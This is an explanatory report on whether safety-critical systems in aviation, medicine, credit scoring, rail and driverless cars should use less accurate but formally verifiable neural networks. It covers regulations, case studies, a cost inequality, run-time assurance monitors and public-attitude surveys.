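Public accounts describe the architecture only as a "compact neural network". The stated reason for using it was efficiency, because it replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. Collins has published no comparison with a more accurate or less checkable network. In a 2023 talk, Cofer gave "3-layer feed-forward neural network with tanh activation functions" as an example of the architectural information that might be enough at level D. Cofer did not link this example to the cruise-level function, but it is a smooth network, for which no complete verifier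 is known. At level D, Cofer expected testing to be the main evidence, as it already is for ordinary software.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), an academic study, similarly considers ordinary deep convolutional networks and requires their weights to stay fixed during operation.

For later projects, the FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for the trained model:

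- how closely its output matches the data used to build it
- what it does inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

A verifier can help with two of these, the model's behaviour and its sensitivity to small changes. The other four depend on data and statistics, and an architecture that is easy to verify doesn't make them easier to establish. Robustness proofs are evidence about the model itself, so they may suit the FAA's approach better than they suit the draft European standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that this standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model.

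AIA, which represents US aerospace manufacturers, argues that regulators should assess the role of machine learning within the whole system instead of regulating the model. It also argues that a system using machine learning should face no stricter safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. Under this approach, ordinary networks would face no extra requirements, but companies couldn't expect easier treatment for building verifiable ones.

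Some companies limit how much machine learning they have to verify. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, told the same panel as Ford that only three functions in its autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand said machine learning performs better where the aircraft has to recognize what it sees. Conventional software handles the rest, so Joby avoids part of the verification problem without changing the networks.

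### Formal methods on a bearing-life estimator

EASA and Collins tried proofs on an industrial deep learning model in a project called ForMuLA, whose report came out in April 2023. The model estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment will last, and maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground.

Engineers can write physical knowledge about a bearing as a precise requirement, which they can't do for most image tasks. For example, if the measured signs of wear increase and nothing else changes, the estimated remaining life should not go up, a property called monotonicity. The team also checked stability, meaning that a small change in a measurement changes the estimate only slightly, and robustness to inputs near the edge of the permitted conditions. They used statistical methods to check data quality.

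EASA's results summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can supply evidence for some of the objectives in EASA's guidance. It gives no count of the properties proved and reports no change to the network to make the proofs easier. The project therefore shows that engineers may be able to prove useful properties of a network that wasn't designed to be easy to verify, at least when the network is fairly small. The summary does not measure how much performance a network loses when it is designed to be verifiable.

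EASA found that the tools needed further development to handle larger problems, and it called for research on models with many inputs. This fits the competition results described earlier, in which the number of inputs that can vary often predicted difficulty better than the number of parameters. For the bearing network, a longer history of measurements means more inputs. The network has since served as a benchmark in VNN-COMP.

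Cofer's talk also reports that Collins and Boeing researchers used Marabou to check a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found a fault in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Attempting a proof can uncover faults like this even when no regulator gives credit for it.

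### Standards for industry, roads and railways

The document that comes closest to rewarding checkability is *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, the discipline of making sure that control equipment works when safety depends on it. The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that establish the properties they need.
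- Class III: no known set of methods would be sufficient.

A small network that a verifier can check over its whole input range would have a better claim to Class I or II than a large one that nobody can analyse. A designer who simplified a network to move it up a class would lose some performance in exchange for the better classification. But the class depends on what engineers can establish about the technology, so a small smooth network could qualify for the same class as a binarized one. The report is also only informative, so it sets no requirements, and a favourable class doesn't entitle a product to approval.

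*ISO/PAS 8800*, a specification for AI in road vehicles published at the end of 2024, takes the more common approach of asking manufacturers to build a safety argument from evidence about requirements, data, training, testing and performance on the road. That argument could include a formal proof, but the specification doesn't prescribe a type of network.

Railways have long used proofs to verify software, though only conventional software. The driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, run safety software that engineers derived step by step from a mathematical specification, proving almost 28,000 conditions in the process. The trains don't need image recognition because the track is closed off, so the developers never had to choose between an accurate network and a provable program.

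On open track, however, a driverless train has to detect obstacles. EN 50128, the European railway software standard until 2023, advised against using AI to correct faults at the higher safety levels and provided no way to certify trained networks. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. No main-line railway seems to have used a network of binary neurons or logic gates to perform a safety function.

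### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized far more AI systems than aviation regulators have. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a model's architecture, data and performance, but it favours no particular type of model. The FDA's public summaries usually give too little detail to show how many manufacturers chose a simpler network so that others could check it.

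One well-documented device did use a more readable design. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. It has separate detectors for different signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and a second algorithm combines their outputs. Most research systems of the time went straight from image to diagnosis with a single network or several similar ones.

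Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues favored this design because it resembles how clinicians look for the disease and because they considered it less vulnerable to small changes in an image. The trial that supported authorization enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics. The system detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of the people who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

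In 2016, two groups published results on the same public collection of retinal photographs, Messidor-2, which allows a rough estimate of the accuracy lost. One tested an earlier version of IDx-DR. The other, led by Varun Gulshan at Google, tested networks that went directly from image to diagnosis.

| System (2016) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, earlier version | 96.8% | 87.0% |
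| Google's networks | 96.1% | 93.9% |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases detected, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. At nearly the same sensitivity, the design with separate detectors raised false alarms on 13% of healthy cases, compared with 6% for Google's. The architecture may not account for most of this difference, because the groups used different training data and different experts to establish the correct diagnoses. One group also counted people, while the other counted images.

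IDx-DR is still the closest example of a safety-relevant device in use whose makers chose its structure partly so that people could follow it. However, its individual detectors are convolutional networks, so the structure makes the system easier to understand but not easier to verify formally.

### Credit scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require US lenders that refuse an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons on request, and many lenders send them automatically. The requirement applies to each decision, so test results for the whole model don't satisfy it. This gives lenders a reason to restrict their models, and aviation rules give avionics companies no such reason.

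Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, launched NeuroDecision in 2018. It uses a neural network constrained to be monotone, which means that increasing a given input can move the score in only one direction. For example, a network might take the length of an applicant's credit history and the unused share of their credit limit, and the score should never fall when either one increases. The network is guaranteed to meet this requirement if it has no negative weights and no activation function that decreases as its input rises. Increasing either input then raises the outputs of the neurons it feeds or leaves them unchanged, and the same holds for every later layer.

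An auditor can check this property by looking at the signs of the weights. The proof works for sigmoid, ReLU and step neurons, even though sigmoid networks are among the hardest to verify in general. Restricting the weights makes this property trivial to verify, so there is no need to restrict the activation function too.

Monotonicity also helps a lender give sensible reasons for refusing credit. The lender can set each input to its best value in turn and see how much the score improves. If the score would rise by 45 points with no credit in use and by 20 points with the longest possible credit history, the main reason for the refusal is heavy use of existing credit. In an unconstrained network, missing another payment might improve the score, and the lender would have no reasonable explanation to send the applicant.

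Equifax promoted the system as more accurate than logistic regression, the traditional method, which is equivalent to a single sigmoid neuron. Equifax doesn't appear to have published a comparison with an unconstrained network, so the accuracy given up is unknown. It may be small. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2020) compared two kinds of monotone network at predicting loan defaults. Networks with no negative weights were 65.1% accurate, and piecewise-linear networks trained to be monotone and then checked by a verifier were 65.2% accurate. Allowing negative weights barely improved accuracy on this task, but since both kinds of network were monotone, the comparison doesn't show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy.

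The law doesn't require a monotone network. Lenders can use less restricted models and calculate the reasons for a decision afterwards, for example with Shapley values. Equifax's choice therefore shows only that a company may accept a restricted architecture when a rule requires an explanation for every decision.

### Binarized networks in products

Companies have used binarized networks commercially because they are fast and use little power. Xnor.ai, whose founders helped develop XNOR-Net, an early binarized image classifier, sold image recognition for cheap, low-power chips. In 2019 its software ran directly on Wyze's home security cameras and detected people in the video. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020. Neither Xnor.ai nor Wyze published enough detail to show whether every layer of the camera's network was binary, or how much more accurate a larger network would have been.

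A missed person on a home camera is rarely dangerous. Xnor.ai's selling points were cost, battery life and privacy, and neither its networks nor the binarized ImageNet classifiers were meant to be easy to verify. There seems to be no public example of a company deploying a binarized, threshold or logic gate network so that a regulator or auditor could check it.

Such a network could exist without anyone outside the company knowing, since manufacturers often keep their architectures secret. Public records are also worse for industrial machinery than for aircraft, and machinery is where a small network with a few sensor inputs would be easiest to verify and least likely to be noticed. But a company that had accepted lower accuracy to get a proof would have good reason to advertise it.

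### Driverless taxis

Waymo's driverless taxis are the most prominent safety-critical use of neural networks, and the company argues that they are safe largely by citing crash records. The networks its cars use to recognize and predict traffic are much too large for current verifiers. US law doesn't require manufacturers to get a car's software approved before selling or operating the car, although California issues permits for driverless services.

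In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The company made the comparison itself, but chance is unlikely to explain such a difference over so many miles.

This is direct evidence about harm on real roads, which a robustness proof can't provide. A network could be provably robust to small pixel changes and still fail to recognize a cyclist. If Waymo had used only networks that a verifier could handle, and those networks had recognized fewer hazards, more people might have been hurt.

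A system that performs well on average can still fail in unusual situations. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, so these events would not appear in its crash statistics.

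Crash records also provide less evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. US drivers cause roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving would lead to only three or four in 270 million miles. With so few expected deaths, even a large improvement is hard to distinguish from luck.

Aviation regulators can't rely on such records for the most critical functions. The FAA's target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 270 million miles amount to 18 million hours of driving. An aircraft system would need about 170 times as much experience before entering service.

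## When is a weaker but verifiable network worth choosing?

A less accurate but verifiable network is worth choosing if the faults that a proof would rule out are likely to do more harm than the additional ordinary errors. This is easiest to achieve for a controller with few inputs and a precise specification. It is hard for a system that interprets camera images, because nobody can write down most of what it should do. Engineers can sometimes avoid the choice by keeping the more accurate network and adding a simple monitor that takes over when something goes wrong.

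### The decision as an inequality

Ordinary errors are scattered across many situations, and testing shows how often they happen. A systematic fault gives the wrong answer throughout a whole class of situations, such as every encounter with an aircraft approaching from behind on the left. Testing can miss it if that class is rare. The verifiable network is the better choice if:

n × (e<sub>V</sub> − e<sub>A</sub>) × h < q × c × H

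- n is the number of situations the system will face in service.
- e<sub>V</sub> and e<sub>A</sub> are the ordinary error rates of the verifiable network and the more accurate one.
- h is the average harm from one ordinary error.
- q is the chance that the accurate network has a systematic fault that testing missed.
- H is the harm such a fault would do before someone found and corrected it.
- c is the share of that harm that the proof would prevent.

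The left side of the formula is the added harm and the right side is the harm avoided. The formula assumes that engineers correct any fault that verification finds. It leaves out the cost of extra hardware and labour, which would also count against the verifiable network.

The table applies the rule to two imaginary systems. All the figures are invented, and harm is measured in accidents.

| | Collision-avoidance controller | Pedestrian detector |
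|---|---|---|
| Encounters in service | 1 million | 1 million |
| Ordinary accidents, accurate network | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary accidents, verifiable network | 12 | 30 |
| **Added harm** | **2** | **20** |
| Chance of a missed systematic fault | 5% | 20% |
| Accidents the fault would cause | 100 | 200 |
| Share of that harm the proof prevents | 90% | 2% |
| **Harm avoided** | **4.5** | **0.8** |

The verifiable controller is worth choosing, and would still be if the chance of a missed fault were lower, as long as it was above 2.2%. The verifiable detector is not worth choosing, because even if it caused only 2 extra accidents, like the controller, these would outweigh the 0.8 accidents avoided. With 20 extra accidents, the proof would have to prevent more than half of the harm from systematic faults for the detector to be worth choosing.

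More testing can remove the reason to choose a verifiable controller. The possible fault would cause an accident in one encounter out of 10,000. If engineers ran another 50,000 random simulated encounters, they would have a 0.7% chance of missing such a fault. If they found nothing, the chance that the fault exists would fall from 5% to about 0.04%, and the proof would no longer justify two extra accidents. This assumes that the simulations resemble real encounters.

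Giving up accuracy for a proof makes the most sense when a fault is too rare for testing to find but too harmful to accept. For example, 50,000 tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears in one encounter out of 10 million, but on an airliner that fault could kill hundreds of people. A proof is also more useful if someone might attack the system, because an attacker can search for the rare situation that triggers the fault and cause it deliberately.

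### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A proof about a pedestrian detector prevents little harm because it covers only the specified property, usually robustness to small pixel changes. An unusual coat changes the image far more than that, so a provably robust network can still miss a pedestrian wearing one.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* describes a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. To make the network simple enough for the verifier Marabou, its creators reduced each image to 8 × 16 pixels. They divided a larger image into boxes of 256 pixels and kept one brightness value for each box.

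The network's average squared error was four to six times higher at night than in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud. Night images made up a quarter of the training data, so a lack of them doesn't explain the difference. A robustness proof would not reveal the problem, because an estimate can be wrong and still barely change when the pixels change slightly. It would be more useful to verify that the estimate is always close to the true position, but someone would first have to define every image the camera could record from each position.

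Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford University tried a partial solution in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a second network to generate runway images from an aircraft's position and heading, then verified the two networks together. Their proof concerns the aircraft's movement, which is what matters for safety. But it covers only images the generator can produce, so it could miss a fault triggered by, say, snow or an unfamiliar runway.

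### Incomplete specifications can still catch faults

A requirement can expose an error without defining the right answer. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a medical example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

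The requirement "asthma must never lower the predicted risk" would catch this fault without specifying the correct risk for any patient. Simple requirements have also exposed faults in aircraft systems, including the ACAS Xu network whose advisory differed from the one in its lookup table and the Boeing network that failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft.

The pneumonia researchers gave up accuracy when they chose logistic regression over a neural network. The network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, but they feared that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. A current verifier could probably check the asthma requirement on a small network like theirs, so the same team might not have to give up that accuracy today. They would still have to think of the requirement first, whereas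 a person reading a simple model can notice a problem that nobody expected.

Incomplete specifications are a better argument for running a verifier than for choosing a weaker network. Engineers can search for counterexamples on almost any network, including one too large to verify. They need a verifiable architecture only if they want to prove that no counterexample exists. In the hypothetical pedestrian example, raising the share of harm prevented from 2% to 10% would avoid 4 accidents, still far fewer than the 20 that the weaker network adds.

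### Bounding an unrestricted network

Run-time assurance checks a system while it operates instead of proving in advance that it will behave well. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations from NASA, describe four parts around the network:

1. An input check makes sure that the sensor data are valid.
2. A monitor looks for signs that the system is about to become unsafe.
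3. A switch disconnects the network when the monitor finds a problem.
4. A simpler backup takes control and keeps the system safe, possibly with reduced performance.

Suppose a drone must never cross a boundary. It flies at 10 metres per second, and its backup can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, and a half-second delay adds another 5. If the monitor switches to the backup 30 metres from the boundary, the drone stops in time whatever the network does. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the brakes, but the network can have any architecture.

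This protection reduces performance near the boundary, because the drone can't fly at full speed within 30 metres of it. At 5 metres per second, the drone could get to within about 9 metres before the monitor stepped in. Doubling the backup's braking strength would reduce the 30 metres to 17.5.

Aircraft already use similar systems. Brat and Pai give the example of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which warns military pilots when they are about to hit the ground and takes control if they don't respond. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. It needs no model of how pilots make decisions, much as a monitor can protect against a network that nobody understands. The safety nets for ACAS Xu also keep an unrestricted network, but where the backup is used is set in advance.

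### The cost of a monitor, and how it can fail

The monitor and backup need rigorous verification because they are the last line of defence. Brat and Pai recommend that the assurance level of both match the worst outcome they are meant to prevent, and never be lower than the network's. They also recommend that engineers assure the network itself. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard, allows run-time assurance for functions that have not gone through the usual development checks, though it warns designers not to use it to compensate for poor design. A monitor therefore adds to the work on the network if regulators follow Brat and Pai's recommendation, but could replace much of that work if they follow the standard.

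Engineers may accept more false alarms when missing a hazard would have severe consequences, but each false alarm interrupts the system and some cause harm. Suppose the vehicle with the hypothetical pedestrian detector also has a radar that brakes for any object within stopping distance. If the radar prevented half of the 40 accidents expected from systematic faults but caused 5 through needless braking, there would be 15 fewer accidents overall, whereas the weaker verifiable network would add about 19. The radar has an easier task because it only has to detect an object, not recognize a person.

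Brat and Pai's recommendations point to several ways in which run-time assurance can fail:

- The same event can disable both the network and the monitor, for example if both rely on one sensor.
- The monitor can receive wrong data. If the drone's GPS position is off by 40 metres, the drone can cross the boundary even though the monitor's code is correct.
- The monitor can react too late, or the backup can take over in a situation from which it can't recover.
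- The system can switch back and forth between the network and the backup, which may make it unstable.

GPS receivers can reduce the risk of wrong data by checking whether signals from different satellites agree. This check is another incomplete specification, because it can detect an inconsistency even when the receiver's true position is unknown.

The runway system lacks an adequate backup. Its input filter blocks images unlike those the network was trained on, which prevents bad estimates but can leave the aircraft without any. The GE researchers classify the loss of all estimates during landing as catastrophic, the same severity as misleading ones. The design includes three cameras, each with its own filter and network, but fog could affect all three at once. Unlike a drone, which can often hover or land when its network fails, an aircraft moving fast along a runway still needs steering.

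*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a broader FAA assessment published in June 2026, evaluates run-time assurance as one of several ways to reduce risk. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring.

### What people say they would accept

The inequality weights all accidents equally, but people may also care whether anyone can account for a decision. Surveys have covered explanations rather than proofs, so they are only indirect evidence about verifiable networks. A proof may protect a patient without giving them an explanation they could use to question a diagnosis.

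*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments on the trade-off, with seven studies and 2,475 participants. In samples representative of the US and UK populations, people rated the importance of understandable AI at about 3.7 out of 5 on average, and higher for decisions that had high stakes or involved scarce resources.

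In two of the studies, participants traded accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average they preferred accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. The preference was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. The question may have favoured accuracy, because a completely inaccurate AI is useless however explainable it is. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned "mistakes", might have influenced the answers.

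Citizens' juries give people more time and information. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two UK juries of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts, discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems an organization should use:

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
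|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the health scenarios, jurors argued that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. In recruitment and criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and challenge bias. Some also doubted that an AI could judge whether someone would reoffend, so they may not have believed the extra accuracy was real.

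The witnesses differed between scenarios, which might have affected the votes. The health scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, while the other witnesses were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the juries' findings and argued that they could be interpreted differently, partly because explanations can take different forms.

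A Danish experiment seems to contradict the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 adults to choose repeatedly between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six ways. From these choices, they estimated how much each feature mattered:

| Feature | Share of total weight |
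|---|---|
| Whether a physician is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| Explanation | 27.3% |
| Testing for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | 3.0% |
| Severity of the disease | 1.5% |

However, every system in the experiment performed at least as well as a physician, so the 6.6% measures how much people value performance above that level. Ploug and colleagues note that performance would probably have mattered more if some systems had been worse than a physician. The result is weak evidence that people would accept more wrong diagnoses in return for an explanation.

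The wording of the options may also explain a newer result. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% chose an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and a comprehensible decision path, while 29.8% chose one with "a higher accuracy" but no comprehensible path. The question did not specify how much the accuracy differed, so patients could reasonably assume that the explainable system was good enough. The sample was also not random, since hospital staff handed out the questionnaires and displayed them in places such as waiting rooms.

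These results are consistent if people first want a system to be accurate enough, and then value an explanation more than further accuracy. For a verifiable network, this would mean that a small loss of accuracy might be easy to defend if the network stayed above an acceptable level, but a loss that took it below human performance would not be. No study has tested this directly.

### Clinicians and engineers

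Professionals also disagree about explanations. van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a study of AI that reads heart traces, most clinicians said they didn't need to understand the algorithm if high accuracy was guaranteed. Some said they have no time to examine its reasoning in an emergency. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on interviews with 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care, found that the experts valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases.

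Clinicians' opinions of an AI's explanation may not predict how it affects their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and whether it changed the dose they prescribed. On average, adding a simple explanation to the AI's recommendation did not substantially change their decisions.

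No published survey seems to have measured how much accuracy engineers or certifiers would give up for a formal proof. The closest evidence from engineers is a 2020 study by Wanner and colleagues, which Ploug and colleagues summarize. In it, industry experts chose between AI systems for maintaining aircraft turbines. Performance accounted for 61% of their preference, explainability for 20% and the effort of setting up the system for 19%.

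### London's case for accuracy and Rudin's for interpretability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against sacrificing accuracy for explanations. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing how it works, because evidence shows that these drugs help patients. London would hold AI to the same standard, with careful tests of its accuracy for a specific use. Requiring an interpretable model that makes more mistakes could harm patients. Interpretable models can also mislead, because a readable rule may reflect a correlation in the data rather than a cause. For example, one model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, when asthmatic patients had survived more often because they received more intensive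 care.

Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, argues that high-stakes decisions need models that people can understand, and that these models usually need not be less accurate. She proposes banning opaque models for certain decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well. London's argument gives no reason to oppose this rule, because the added harm in the inequality would be zero. Rudin and London disagree mainly about how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists and whether test results are enough when none does.

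Test results may not reflect how people use a system. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that an accurate but opaque system can lead to worse final decisions, because people struggle to work with a system that gives no reasons. A doctor might overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. A trial could detect this only if it measured doctors' decisions when using the system as well as the system's accuracy. A formal proof about the network would not solve the problem, since it gives the doctor no reason to accept or reject a particular diagnosis.

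Trials also miss rare faults. In a trial of 900 people, like IDx-DR's, a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 41% chance of not appearing. If it appeared once, it would look like an ordinary error. Doctors can often accept this risk because each mistake affects one patient, and they can keep checking the system's results after approval. Engineers who build flight controllers can rely less on learning from failures, because a single one can destroy an aircraft. London's comparison with aspirin is therefore much less convincing for flight controllers, where engineers can often write a precise specification and have the most to gain from proving that the network meets it.
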